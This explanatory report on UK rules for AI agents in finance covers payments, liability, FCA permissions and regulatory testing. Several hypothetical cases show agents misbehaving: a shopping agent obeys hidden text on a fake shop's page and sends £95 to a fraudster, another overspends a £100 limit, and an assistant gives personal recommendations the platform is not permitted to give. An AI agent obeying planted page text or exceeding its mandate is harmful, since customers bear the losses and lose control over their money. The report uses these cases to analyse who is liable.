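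An employee who approves decisions without reading them doesn't count as meaningfully involved. A person who reviews a decision at the customer's request also needs the information and authority to change it.

Since June 2026, firms have also had to give people a way to make data protection complaints and acknowledge those complaints within 30 days. A single letter from a customer about a refused loan can therefore start two procedures with different deadlines. She can take her complaint about how she was treated to the ombudsman and her complaint about her data to the Information Commission.

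## What should a firm do when a customer's own agent gets in touch or pays?

A firm can test, restrict and switch off its own agent, but it has much less control over a personal AI agent that a customer got from a technology company. It may not even know that the agent is using the customer's account.

These agents still account for little business in the UK, but their use is growing. The department store John Lewis has said AI agents make up 2.5% of searches, up from 0.3% a year earlier, according to *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the defence and security think tank RUSI. In China, Alipay's system handled 120 million payments started by agents in one week of February 2026, Mills reports.

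On its November page, the FCA asks firms to prepare for customers' agents but leaves them to work out how. Payments raise the hardest questions, because the law on who bears a loss assumes that a person decided to pay.

### Recognising an agent and its authority

Suppose a customer asks her agent to check her bank balance and pay a bill. The agent might use open banking, which lets authorised companies read account data or start payments through a dedicated connection, with the customer's consent. The company identifies itself with a digital certificate, so the bank knows which company is making the request, but not necessarily whether the customer or the agent chose to pay. If the agent instead logs in to the bank's website with her password, it looks to the bank as if the customer has logged in.

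The UK has no legal definition of an agent's identity and no register of the companies that operate agents. Mills warns that a firm therefore cannot tell a genuine agent from an impersonator. He wants firms to be able to trace each action back through the agent to a person.

For now, a bank can look for signs of an agent, such as forms completed faster than a person could manage. But a blind customer's screen reader may also move through a page unusually, and a criminal's software may behave exactly like a customer's agent. A better approach is to give agents their own route into the bank, require them to identify themselves there, and make that route more useful than logging in with a password.

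Banks already deal with people who act for customers, such as a daughter who holds a power of attorney. They check who she is and keep a copy of the document that gives her authority. For an agent, the bank needs a similar record of who granted the mandate, to which agent, for what actions, up to what amount and until when. Mills says the firm must be able to show that an action falls within a "valid, live and properly scoped" delegation.

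Keeping the record up to date may be the hardest part. If the woman cancels the mandate in the agent's app on Tuesday and the app doesn't notify the bank, the bank may still accept the agent's payments on Wednesday. The bank should let her cancel with the bank directly, and should check with the agent's supplier before each payment that the mandate is still in force.

The bank also has to decide what it will let the agent do, whatever the customer has allowed. It should never treat permission to read her account as permission to make payments from it. It could accept balance checks and payments to people she has paid before, but contact her directly before it adds a new payee, accepts a loan application or changes her address.

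When something goes wrong, a customer needs to be able to stop her agent without losing access to her money. If the bank can only freeze the whole account, she may hesitate to report a problem when her rent is due. Staff who take her call need to see what the agent did and on what authority. The bank should also send important warnings to her as well as to the agent, since the Consumer Duty requires it to give customers information they can use, and an agent could click past a scam warning without her seeing it.

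### Approving each payment or setting limits

Business Quarter reports that the FCA's guidance for consumers describes several ways to give an agent authority, including approving each transaction and letting the agent act within limits set beforehand.

Having the customer approve each transaction fits the present law better. She sees the shop, the item and the price before she confirms, and the bank has a record of her consent to that payment. This works well for a new boiler but would be tiresome for 30 small grocery orders. Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has said that relying on a human to check everything an agent does is unlikely to be realistic (quoted in Pinsent Masons' *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like*).

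Preset limits save her the trouble, but they have to be precise. A "£100 limit" could apply to each purchase, each day or each month, and may or may not include delivery. If it applies to each purchase, an agent could spend £475 in an afternoon on five £95 purchases without exceeding it.

The law firm Ashfords argues in *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) that a provider has to turn the customer's consent into limits its system can apply, including limits on amounts, payees, frequency and duration, and rules for when the agent must ask again. A clause in which the customer authorises the agent to act is not enough. Vague limits can leave the customer with formal consent but little real control.

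If the customer also agrees the limit with her bank, the bank can block a larger payment even if the agent ignores its instructions.

### How the payment rules work

The Payment Services Regulations 2017 count a payment as authorised only when the customer making it has agreed to that payment, or to a series that includes it. She must consent in the form, and by the procedure, agreed with her bank or other payment provider. She can consent in advance, and she can withdraw her consent to a series at any time, after which any later payments in the series are unauthorised. A standing permission for an agent may fit this wording. But an agent may choose both the payee and the amount, whereas a customer with a subscription knows whom she is paying and roughly how much.

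Authentication is a separate step, in which the bank checks that the person paying is its customer. For most online payments the bank must use strong customer authentication, which requires two of three things: something the customer knows, such as a password; something she has, such as her phone; and something she is, such as her fingerprint. The check must also be tied to the amount and payee. Pinsent Masons points out that an agent has no fingerprint. The exemptions are limited to cases such as small payments and regular payments of the same amount to the same payee, which do not suit an agent that shops around.

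If a customer denies authorising a payment, her bank has to prove that it authenticated the payment, recorded it correctly and had no technical fault. Even then, a record that somebody used her card or login does not necessarily prove that she authorised the payment. This rule matters for agents because the bank's log may show a valid credential but not what the customer told the agent to buy.

A bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day after it learns of it. The customer must report the payment without undue delay, and at most 13 months after the money left her account. She can lose the refund if she acted fraudulently or was grossly negligent with her security details, although for most online purchases only fraud counts. *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing* (Coyle, 2026) explains that the bank generally has to refund her if it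 should have used strong authentication and didn't. Coyle also notes that the Financial Ombudsman Service has treated payments as authorised where a customer gave somebody unrestricted access to a card and PIN. A bank could similarly argue that a customer who gives an agent her password has authorised the payments it makes.

If the agent's supplier starts the payment through open banking, the customer's bank still refunds her first, and can then recover the money from the supplier if the supplier was at fault. Addleshaw Goddard says that companies with permission to start payments remain responsible for their systems, even autonomous ones, but that it is unclear who has "initiated" a payment when an agent decides to make it.

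In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal tricks somebody into sending a bank transfer. The payment is authorised, so the refund rule doesn't apply, but since October 2024 the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) has required banks to reimburse most victims, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. Customers made 126,000 APP fraud claims between October 2024 and June 2025, around 15% fewer than in the same period a year earlier, according to a joint response by the FCA and PSR.

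A customer may have other protection as well, depending on what she bought and how she paid.

| Protection | When it applies | The catch for a purchase of about £100 |
|---|---|---|
| APP fraud reimbursement | UK bank transfers to a fraudster | The bank may deduct up to £100 from the claim, unless the customer was vulnerable to the scam |
| Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 | Credit card purchases where the seller breaks the contract or misdescribes the item | The item must cost more than £100, and paying through another company's wallet can remove the protection |
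| Chargeback | Disputed card payments, under the card network's rules | It is not a legal right, and the agent's poor choice is not normally a ground |
| 14-day right to cancel | Most online purchases from a business | She may have to pay for the return, and tickets for a set date and made-to-order goods are excluded |

### One dehumidifier and a £100 limit

Suppose the woman's flat is damp. She tells her agent to find and buy a dehumidifier for no more than £100, and she doesn't ask to approve the purchase.

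The agent spends £90 at a genuine shop but buys a humidifier, which will make the flat damper. The payment was within her limit and went to the shop the agent chose, so it was almost certainly authorised and her bank owes her nothing. The shop isn't at fault either if it described the machine correctly. She can cancel within 14 days of delivery and get her £90 back, so she probably loses only the postage. If the agent had bought a non-refundable train ticket for the wrong day, she could have lost the full price.

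She could claim against the agent's supplier for failing to use reasonable care and skill. Coyle expects that in many consumer disputes the law will treat an AI's error as a failure of performance under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which offers remedies such as a repeat of the service or a reduction in its price. These remedies are of little use if the agent was cheap and the purchase was expensive. She would have a stronger claim if the supplier had promised impartial choices but knowingly designed the agent to favour products that earned the supplier more money.

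Now suppose the agent buys the right machine but pays £140. Malcolm Dowden of the law firm Pinsent Masons says that nobody can allocate the loss until they work out whether the agent exceeded its authority (*‘High’ priority to establish agentic payment protocols, says UK Treasury* (2026)). The agent plainly exceeded the woman's instructions, but she may not have told her bank what they were.

If she had agreed the £100 limit with the bank, she did not consent to the £140 payment in the agreed form. The bank should have blocked it and will probably have to refund her. It is less clear whether she could get back the full £140 and keep a dehumidifier worth that much. An ombudsman would probably expect her to return it.

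If a customer gave her £100 limit only to the agent, the bank can reasonably argue that she consented, because the payment came through a method she had set up and nothing suggested a problem. She would reply that she had consented only to purchases up to £100, and that the bank's log does not prove otherwise. The answer is uncertain until a court or the ombudsman decides such a case. It seems fairest for the agent's supplier to pay, since its product failed to follow a clear instruction, but she might have to pursue a foreign technology company for £40.

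Pinsent Masons suggests that regulators could split authorisation into two stages, asking first whether the customer gave the agent authority and then whether each payment stayed within that authority. The company that deployed the agent might take some responsibility for the second stage. Under this approach, the customer would not bear the loss just because they had once switched the agent on.

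In the third case, a fraudster sets up a fake shop and hides text on the page telling the agent that this shop has the best price and accepts only bank transfers. The agent sends £95, but no dehumidifier arrives. Fraudsters don't always need hidden text. RUSI reports that criminals set up copies of the shoe brand Russell & Bromley's website after the company went into administration in January 2026 and the site closed, and that a scam-checking service found some of the copies in ChatGPT's shopping answers.

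The bank could say the payment was authorised because it was within the agent's limit. The woman could then ask for APP reimbursement, but the rules define the fraud as manipulating, deceiving or persuading "a consumer", and the criminal deceived her software. As RUSI explains, the payment may therefore qualify for neither type of refund. She could argue that a criminal who fools her agent has deceived her through it, and that reimbursement was meant to cover such tricks, but the rules don't settle the point. They also don't settle whether she was careless if the bank showed a scam warning and the agent ignored it.

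Even if she wins that argument, she may get nothing, because the bank can deduct up to £100 and her claim is for £95. She would probably have done better if the agent had paid by card, since she could have asked for a chargeback when the machine didn't arrive. A small business could lose more. RUSI's example is an agent that settles routine invoices below £1,000. If a fraudster changed the bank details on a £950 invoice and the reimbursement rules applied, the business could get back £850, with each bank paying £425. If the rules didn't apply, and the payment counted as authorised, the business could lose all £950.

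The cases of the £140 payment and the fake shop both depend on the legal status of an AI agent. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, explained the difficulty in a speech in July. A principal is normally responsible for what an agent does within its remit, and an agent that goes beyond it becomes responsible itself. An AI system has no legal personality, so it cannot take on that responsibility. Bailey asked whether it is really a tool, which would make its user liable for everything it does.

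If the agent is only a tool, the woman would find it harder to disown the £140 payment, because she would have made it herself using the agent. But the fraudster would then arguably have deceived her, which would give her a better claim to reimbursement for the £95. A bank that uses the tool argument to defend the first payment should expect the customer to use it to claim back the second.

### What changed in 2026

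The government and the FCA reviewed these rules in 2026 but had not resolved the main uncertainties by early December. In March the FCA said it would consider "whether change or development of regulation is needed to support agentic AI payments" (Payment Expert, 2026). In July HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) sought views on whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments still work when an agent pays, according to Lewis Silkin (2026).

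The Treasury acknowledged that the existing regulations "may not fully facilitate the use of agentic AI". In a separate plan for AI in financial services, it gave "high" priority to a trust framework for agentic payments. It wants work on who is accountable when agents transact, how to verify an agent's identity, and common technical standards. Industry would lead on the standards, but the government is open to legislating where necessary.

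The consultation also proposes to move many detailed payment rules from legislation into the FCA Handbook. The FCA could then change them after consulting, without waiting for ministers to amend the regulations. The FCA and PSR confirm in their joint response that the government will start by removing the statutory requirements on strong customer authentication, which should let the FCA write rules that suit agents better. A&O Shearman reports that the government is also considering making senior managers at payment and e-money institutions more accountable, which could narrow the gap with banks.

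The PSR commissioned an independent review of its APP fraud policies, including the reimbursement requirement. The final report is due by the third quarter of 2026. Simmons & Simmons' *Payments View* (2026) lists a PSR roadmap on APP scams among the summer's developments. On 2 December, RUSI still described the treatment of manipulated agents as a grey area.

Until that changes, firms can settle some questions by contract. Freshfields (2026) suggests that payment providers agree with agent developers how to share losses. Such a contract would decide who ultimately pays, but it could not remove a customer's right to a refund. Ashfords warns that an agent's payment may involve an AI provider, a wallet company, a bank and a merchant, each of which may call itself a mere technical intermediary. Their contracts should state who checks the mandate, who watches for fraud, and who keeps the record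 of what the agent did.

### Mills's building blocks

Mills identifies six things that agents need before they can handle people's money reliably, and finds gaps in all of them.

| Building block | What it has to provide | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Reliable information about the customer's goals, her finances, the products available and the results | Her information is scattered across firms, and there is no universal product catalogue that software can read |
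| Identity | A link between a verified person and an identifiable agent | Agents have no recognised identity of their own |
| Authorisation and delegation | Limited authority that she can withdraw and a firm can check immediately | There is no standard mandate for a wide range of financial actions |
| Payments | A way for the agent to carry out the decision | The rules assume that a human approves |
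| Liability | A known answer to who pays for a mistake | Firms cannot tell how a loss would fall |
| Supervision and audit | A record of what the agent did, on what authority and with what result | Regulators see little beyond what private schemes choose to disclose |

The gaps affect one another. Mills argues that if a firm can't tell who would pay for another company's mistake, it will probably insist that the customer confirm every step. The customer's agent can then find a better savings account but can't move money into it until she confirms.

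He recommends that the FCA consider leading work on a trusted framework for agents. The framework would set minimum conditions for an agent that acts for a consumer, including a valid instruction, a link to an identified person, and a mandate that a firm can verify, with a scope, limits and a way to withdraw it. It would also explain how existing accountability rules apply and what evidence of an agent's behaviour firms need.

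One way to build it is a "trusted agent protocol", a common set of requirements for firms that build agents. Mills prefers to develop standards through open finance, the planned extension of open banking to products such as savings, pensions and insurance, though he says both could be developed at the same time. Open finance would give the standards a wide reach, but it may take longer to mature than agents do. He also considers an international protocol and one for the whole UK economy, though the latter might exceed the FCA's powers.

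The FCA has taken up at least part of the idea. In October it said it planned a framework for agentic finance covering agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

### What industry has built

Companies have not waited for a public standard. Mastercard and Visa are piloting payments by agents. Mastercard's scheme gives a registered agent a token, a substitute for the card number that works only for that agent and within limits the cardholder has agreed. Visa's scheme lets an approved agent attach a digital signature to its messages, so that a shop can distinguish it from other automated traffic. (Visa calls this the Trusted Agent Protocol, which is easily confused with the public one that Mills discusses.)

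Stripe, a payments company, and OpenAI developed the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which lets agents place orders with businesses. Many firms also use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that connects AI systems to outside data and tools. Stripe uses MCP to let agents read payment data, create checkout pages and manage subscriptions. Mills points out that MCP was designed for general use and lacks strong guarantees of identity, clear mandates and strong audit standards.

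UK banks already support variable recurring payments, which are close to a mandate with preset limits. The customer authenticates once and sets a maximum for each payment and each period. An authorised company can then start payments within those limits without asking her again, and her bank rejects any that exceed them. Mills writes that open banking consent requires a human to click "approve" and can't accommodate an agent that acts over days or weeks, but that seems too sweeping for these payments. Variable recurring payments suit an agent that pays a known company or moves money between the customer's own accounts, but they suit one that chooses a new shop each time much less well. Their availability is also limited, though A&O Shearman reports that the Treasury's consultation proposes a new right of access to them.

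Private schemes can protect customers well, but the protection varies between schemes. The woman with the dehumidifier might be able to cancel her agent's authority immediately on one platform but only at the end of the day on another. Mills says that the systems being developed do not work with one another, and that having to support several is disproportionately expensive for small firms. Breeden has warned of "walled gardens", in which each AI company or payment system has its own protocol and agents can't easily work outside it.

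### Whether to refuse

A bank has good reason to be wary of an outside agent, because it doesn't know how the agent reaches its decisions and can't test each new version. RUSI reports that Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, warned in October about "rogue agents" and urged customers to understand the risk of a "liability transfer". Freshfields thinks banks could face large losses if regulators share out the cost of agents' mistakes as they do with APP fraud. If one fake shop fooled a popular agent used by 10,000 customers, and each lost £95, banks could face claims of £950,000.

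When an agent pays from a wallet it controls, the firm that receives the money may not know whose it is. Suppose an insurer accepts a £600 premium from such a wallet and the customer later cancels the policy. If the insurer sends the refund to the wallet, the agent could spend it before the customer notices. The insurer should find out who owns the wallet before it accepts the payment and agree with the customer where any refund will go. If the wallet holds stablecoins (digital tokens meant to keep a steady value against a currency), neither APP reimbursement nor chargeback would normally be available.

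But banks also have a commercial reason to refuse agents. Mills says UK consumers keep £300 billion in low-interest accounts. If agents moved it all to accounts that paid one percentage point more, savers would gain £3 billion a year, much of it at the expense of the banks that hold the money now. A bank that refuses agents for safety reasons therefore also protects its cheapest deposits. Mills notes that an established bank could even build a connection for agents that technically complies with an industry standard but reveals as little as possible.

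The law already limits when a bank can refuse a customer's agent. If the customer consents, the bank must let an authorised open banking company read her accounts or start payments, and it can block the company only for well-evidenced reasons related to unauthorised or fraudulent access. It must also treat a payment order sent this way like one from the customer herself, unless it has an objective reason not to. So the bank can't refuse an authorised company just because the company uses an agent. It has more freedom to refuse an agent that logs in with the customer's password or belongs to a company without the necessary permission.

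Accepting every agent wouldn't guarantee more competition either. If most people relied on two or three agents, the companies that supply those agents could decide which savings accounts customers see, and might charge banks for a good position. Mills warns that open finance could help large technology companies more than small financial ones.

For most firms, the sensible course is to set separate rules for each type of action an agent might take. A bank could let identified agents read balances and make payments to existing payees within a limit that the bank itself enforces. For new payees and larger sums, it could ask the customer to confirm in the bank's own app, where the agent can't answer for her. It should apply the same conditions to every agent, including its own, and record the fraud or error that each restriction is meant to prevent. If the bank lets its own agent move £5,000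 into one of its savings accounts without confirmation, but makes a rival's agent wait two days to move the same sum out, it will need a very strong reason for the difference.

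## Does an authorised firm need new permissions for its agent?

An authorised firm needs new permission if its agent does regulated work that the firm's existing permission doesn't cover. A large bank may need nothing extra, because it already lends, takes deposits and makes payments. An investment platform or a small lender has a narrower permission, and a single new feature can fall outside it.

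### Adding an activity

A firm's permission specifies the activities it covers and the kinds of product that each activity covers. In a letter about its remit, the FCA (2018) described the definitions of these activities and products as central to its regulation. A permission can also contain limits, such as a ban on dealing with retail customers.

A firm that wants to add an activity applies to vary its permission. Banks and insurers apply to the Prudential Regulation Authority, which needs the FCA's consent, and other firms apply to the FCA. The firm has to explain what it plans to do and show that it has the people, systems and money to do it. The regulator has six months to decide a complete application and twelve to decide an incomplete one, although the FCA aims to be quicker and offers some firms help before they apply. Approval can take much longer than a software release cycle, so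 the firm should work out whether it needs a new permission when it plans a feature.

Payment services are covered by separate legislation. A bank can provide them without a separate permission, but it must tell the FCA before it starts reading customers' accounts at other banks or making payments from them. An investment platform that wants to do the same needs authorisation under the Payment Services Regulations, or just registration if it will only read account data. Varying its permission under the 2000 Act isn't enough. The platform could instead use an open banking company that already has the right permission.

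An authorised firm that goes beyond its permission breaches the 2000 Act, but it doesn't usually commit the crime that an unauthorised business would. The FCA can fine it or restrict its business, and private customers who lose money can sue. The law is stricter for consumer credit, where a firm that exceeds its permission may commit a crime and may be unable to enforce its loans. Providing payment services without the required authorisation or registration is also a crime.

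### Five activities and one more

An agent can come close to each of the five activities on the FCA's November list without crossing the line.

| Activity | Outside the line | Across the line |
|---|---|---|
| Payment services | Reminds a customer that her credit card bill is due on Friday | Pays the bill from her account at another bank |
| Account information services | Builds a budget from figures she types in | Connects to her accounts at other banks and builds the budget from their data |
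| Credit broking | Explains how interest on a loan works | Sends her details to a lender, or fills in the loan application for her |
| Financial promotions | Explains the tax rules for an investment ISA | Urges her to open one before the tax year ends |
| Financial advice | Explains how two funds differ in cost and risk | Tells her which of the two suits her |

A lender that offers its own loans isn't credit broking, but it probably is if its agent turns down an applicant and passes her to another lender. An authorised firm needs no extra permission to issue its own promotions, but those its agent produces must still be fair, clear and not misleading under the FCA's rules.

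"Financial advice" covers several activities that need separate permissions, including advice on investments, mortgages and debts. If an investment platform's assistant tells a customer to pay off her credit card before her car loan, the platform may be giving debt counselling, which few such platforms have permission to do.

The list doesn't include managing investments, although Albu reports that agents making investment decisions are among the FCA's main concerns. A firm manages investments when it uses discretion over a customer's portfolio. If an agent proposes a fund and the customer approves the purchase, the firm is advising the customer and arranging the deal. If the agent buys the same fund without asking, the firm is probably managing the customer's money. The firm may therefore need a different permission when a customer moves from approver to observer on the Mills autonomy spectrum,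 even if the agent makes the same choices.

### When guidance becomes a personal recommendation

Most authorised firms need permission to advise on investments only if they make personal recommendations. A personal recommendation is a recommendation to buy, sell or keep a particular investment that the firm either presents as suitable for the customer or bases on the customer's circumstances. A tip that a firm publishes to everyone, as in a newspaper column, doesn't count.

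A recommendation is personal if it is either based on the customer's circumstances or presented as suitable for them, which limits the value of a disclaimer. If the agent used a customer's age and salary to choose a fund, its recommendation is personal even if the screen displays "this is not advice". Telling a customer "this fund is right for you" is also a personal recommendation, even if the agent had no information about the customer.

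A firm that gives guidance rather than regulated advice can explain products, compare their costs and help customers narrow the choice using criteria they pick themselves. Mills reports that only about 9% of consumers use traditional regulated advice, so these limits on guidance leave a large gap in the help consumers get.

Targeted support, available since April 2026, is meant to fill some of the gap. It lets a firm with a specific permission suggest a pension or investment decision to a group of customers with common characteristics. The firm must define the group and the suggestion in advance, have good reason to think the suggestion would leave people in the group better off, and tell each customer clearly that it hasn't assessed all their circumstances. Targeted support doesn't cover mortgages or debts, where Mills sees the same difficulty in telling guidance from advice.

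Suppose a 34-year-old customer of an investment platform has had £20,000 in cash there for 18 months. The platform's assistant could give her any of these answers:

- **Guidance:** "A global share fund holds companies from many countries, and its value can fall. Here are the charges on the five we offer."
- **Targeted support:** "We suggest that customers who have held more than £10,000 in cash for over a year consider Fund A."
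- **Personal recommendation:** "As you're 34 and rent your home, Fund A would suit you."

Suppose the platform has permission for targeted support but not for advice, and the assistant correctly gives the middle answer. The customer replies, "Is that right for me? I want to buy a flat in three years." Well-trained call centre staff would recognise this as a request for advice and decline to answer. A language model that is trained to be helpful and has her plan, age and balance may well tell her that Fund A is too risky for money she needs so soon and that Fund B would be safer.

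That is probably a better answer for her than the original suggestion, but it is also a personal recommendation, which the platform has no permission to make. The platform also hasn't carried out the suitability checks an adviser must make, so it doesn't know whether she has £9,000 of credit card debt.

A firm can easily miss this. If the assistant has 40,000 conversations a month and one in 200 includes a personal recommendation, the platform makes 200 recommendations a month that it has no permission to make. A compliance officer who reads 100 random conversations has about a 60% chance of finding none of them. A better check would be to search for conversations in which the assistant named a fund after the customer described her plans.

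The platform could also keep personal data away from the model, but then the assistant couldn't tell her that she has £20,000 in cash. A more useful design would have a separate program match customers to groups and choose the approved suggestion, while the model only explains it. The assistant would still have to refuse to answer her follow-up question or pass her to a qualified adviser. If most customers ask that question, the platform should consider applying for permission to advise.

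Mills finds that the line between advice and guidance is clear when people use AI as a tool or work alongside it, but becomes increasingly blurred once the AI makes recommendations. He suggests that if models become more capable and make fewer errors, the FCA could reconsider whether targeted support should let firms use AI in a more individualised way.

### How a product changes category after launch

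Albu reports that the FCA will keep assessing services delivered through agents, including how they change. A firm has to do the same, because a series of small improvements can turn an agent's service into a different business.

Suppose the platform launches its assistant in January to explain funds. In March the assistant connects to customers' bank accounts to look for spare cash, so the platform needs registration to provide account information services. In June the assistant starts to store what customers tell it, and its fund comparisons become personal recommendations. In September it begins moving £200 a month from each customer's bank, which is a payment service. By December it switches funds without asking customers first, and the platform is managing investments.

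The June change is the easiest to miss because engineers would probably describe memory as a way to save customers from repeating themselves, and nobody would think to ask a lawyer about it.

A product can also change category without any new feature. A supplier's update may make the model more likely to name a fund, or the firm may sign a new commercial deal. Mills mentions referral arrangements, paid placement and preferential routing, in which an assistant steers people towards particular providers. If an assistant mentions lenders in passing, it is harder to argue that it only gives information if one of those lenders pays £40 for each customer the assistant sends.

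Before each new feature, model or commercial deal, the firm should therefore ask:

- What can the agent now do, and whose products does it deal with?
- What does it now know about the customer, and does that change what it suggests?
- Does the customer still make the final choice?
- Who pays the firm, and for what?
- Does the firm's permission cover this activity for this product and this type of customer?

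If the answer to the last question is no, the firm has to get permission before it releases the feature. The firm should record the answers and repeat the exercise with real conversations a few weeks after release, since customers may use the agent in ways its designers didn't expect.

### Working with a partner that has no permission

Each company needs permission for the regulated activities it carries on itself. A bank's permission doesn't cover its partner.

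Suppose a technology company builds a loan assistant. If a bank puts the assistant in its own app, under its own name, the bank is dealing with the customer and the technology company is normally just a software supplier. If the technology company instead runs the assistant in its own app and refers borrowers to the bank, the technology company is probably broking credit and needs its own permission.

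The bank is also at risk if the other company is unauthorised. Under section 27 of the 2000 Act, a firm may be unable to enforce an agreement that resulted from someone else's unauthorised regulated activity, unless a court or, for some loans, the FCA allows it. A lender that made 1,000 loans of £5,000 through an unauthorised assistant could have trouble collecting £5 million. The bank should look up the other company on the FCA's public register before it accepts the first customer.

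Since February 2024, most authorised firms have needed a specific permission to approve an unauthorised company's financial promotions. A firm doesn't need that permission to approve its own promotion for a partner to pass on, so a bank can write an advertisement for its investment ISA and let a technology company's assistant display it word for word.

If the assistant rewrites the advertisement for each user, though, the bank hasn't approved what the user reads. The FCA's investment rules also forbid firms from approving promotions for use in a telephone call "or other interactive dialogue". A chat with an AI assistant looks very much like such a dialogue, although this is arguable. The cautious course is to let the partner's assistant show only fixed, approved text.

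A technology company that doesn't want its own authorisation can sometimes become an appointed representative of an authorised firm, known as its principal. In a written contract, the principal accepts responsibility for the regulated business it allows the representative to do. It must notify the FCA at least 30 days before the appointment takes effect and then supervise the representative. An appointed representative can arrange deals, advise and broker credit, but it can't manage investments. The arrangement could therefore suit a small budgeting app whose agent introduces users to one lender, but not a company whose agent manages portfolios.

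It would also be a poor fit for a general-purpose assistant with millions of users, since the principal would have to answer for regulated conversations it may be unable to see. The AI system can't itself be the appointed representative, because the law requires a person or a company. (Payment companies can register "agents" with the FCA under a similar arrangement, but these too are people or businesses.)

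### The complaint about chatbots

Customers of a platform that follows these rules may ask ChatGPT the questions that the platform's own assistant refuses to answer. Regulated firms told Mills that the rules restrict the personalised support they can give, while unregulated AI platforms can have a similar influence without similar duties. PIMFA, the trade body for wealth managers and financial advisers, wants any change to the perimeter to maintain "a level playing field for regulated firms", according to International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*.

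Firms have reason to worry about losing customers this way. In July the FCA surveyed 666 UK adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering buying some. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that about 80% of the less experienced investors had used AI for help with investing, and that 44% of younger respondents wrongly believed that financial information from AI was regulated. The survey covered people already interested in investing, so the figures for all adults under 40 are probably lower.

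The law as written is stricter for chatbot companies than for authorised firms. The personal recommendation test is a concession to authorised firms, while an unauthorised company can need permission for any advice on the merits of a particular investment, personal or not. The firms' complaint is therefore mainly about how the FCA applies the law. According to EconoTimes, the FCA regards general-purpose chatbots as outside its remit but thinks a tool built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within it.

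One possible reason is that a company needs authorisation only if it carries on the activity "by way of business". The maker of a chatbot that also writes poems and plans holidays can argue that it isn't in the business of investment advice. Gareth Fatchett, a solicitor, accepts that there are "genuine legal complications" but argues that the FCA's position deserves serious scrutiny (*Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, 2026). The position looks weakest when a chatbot reads a customer's payslips and then names a fund, because she gets much the same help as she would from an adviser, without the duties an adviser would owe her.

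### The perimeter review

In response to the complaint, Mills made it his first priority recommendation that the FCA consider reviewing general-purpose language models outside the perimeter, and finish within three to six months of his July report. The review would examine how people use these models for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debts, what harm could result, and whether firms could exploit the gap. Lawyers would examine how the "by way of business" test applies to general-purpose tools, and how the rules on advice, promotions and arranging deals apply to a continuous conversation. The FCA would then amend its guidance, recommend that the government make changes, or leave things as they are.

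For the longer term, Mills wants the FCA to consider asking for stronger powers, including under the Designated Activities Regime. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* explains that this regime can apply FCA rules to a specific activity even if the company doing it is not otherwise regulated. The FCA could then, for example, set rules for how a chatbot ranks savings accounts without authorising its maker as a financial firm.

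In early September, members of the House of Lords challenged the FCA over whether to regulate platforms such as ChatGPT (Hughes, 2026, *FCA pressed by Lords over regulating ChatGPT*). About a week later, the FCA was still considering whether to hold a review, according to Hughes (2026, *FCA weighs AI challenge as ChatGPT reshapes insurance distribution*).

On 19 October Jessica Rusu of the FCA said the regulator's answer was to clarify the existing boundary, "not simply to expand our remit" (Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026)). She also said the FCA was building six of Mills's seven recommendations into its current work, though EconoTimes does not identify the seventh. Three days later Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said the FCA would not advocate legislative change on AI (Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026)).

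A request for the government to move the perimeter therefore looks the least likely of the three outcomes Mills listed. Clearer guidance would still help authorised firms, especially if it included sample conversations and marked the sentence at which each one became advice. It would do less to address the complaint that chatbots have an unfair advantage, unless it also changed the FCA's view of which chatbots need permission. The six months Mills allowed end in early January 2027, and the FCA had apparently published no conclusions by early December.

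## How does the FCA test, supervise and enforce?

A firm that isn't sure whether its agent complies with the rules can ask the FCA for help before launch. If the agent then harms customers, the FCA can demand the firm's records, restrict its business and fine it.

### Help before launch

The FCA provides most of its practical help with AI through its AI Lab, which supports firms as they develop AI. The FCA says the lab also helps it decide how to approach the technology.

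| Service | Who it is for | What happens | Latest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercharged Sandbox | Organisations with an early AI idea for UK finance | They build and test it on artificial data, with computing power and mentors | 21 organisations, July to December 2026 |
| AI Live Testing | Firms ready to use an AI system in live markets | They test it with real customers, with advice from the FCA and Advai, an AI testing company | Eight firms, April to December 2026 |
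| Agentic Academy | Firms the FCA selects | A 10-week course on AI | Launched in 2026 |
| Pre-application support | Businesses preparing to apply for permission | They discuss their plans with FCA staff | No fixed groups |

The selection criteria for the FCA's *Supercharged Sandbox* don't require applicants to have FCA permission. They cover how new the idea is, whether it could benefit consumers or markets, and whether the applicant needs the Sandbox. The first group of 22 firms, which finished in January 2026, worked on projects that included agents to detect financial crime. The second group is also testing ways to make payments and shopping by agents safer. Its members include the open banking company TrueLayer, the insurer Scottish Widows and the debt charity Money Advice Trust, but the FCA doesn't say which members are working on which projects. The FCA announced that Anthropic is giving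 the group access to its Claude models. This access is useful to small companies, but it also gives Anthropic an early advantage with firms that may come to depend on it.

Artificial data lets a firm make mistakes without harming anyone, but it can't fully reproduce how customers behave, such as when they change their minds halfway through a transfer. AI Live Testing comes closer because real customers take part in a controlled setting, Retail Banker International reports. The first group of seven firms included NatWest, Monzo and Santander and tested uses such as debt resolution and complaints handling, according to Digital Watch's *FCA launches AI Live Testing for UK financial firms*. The FCA (2026) says the second group includes Barclays, Experian, GoCardless and UBS and that its projects include payments by AI agents, but again doesn't say which firm is testing these payments.

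The tests have three phases, according to *Live Updates*, a regulatory monitoring service. The testers find out what the system does, check the firm's framework for assessing it, and then test the system. Firms must document their controls and human oversight as well as the model.

Pre-application support is more useful to a firm whose main problem is getting permission. FCA staff can discuss which activities the agent involves and what an application needs to contain, but they don't promise approval. The Regulatory Sandbox, a separate and older programme, lets businesses try a new product on a limited number of customers. An unauthorised business can get a restricted permission for the trial.

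### What firms learned, and whether taking part protects them

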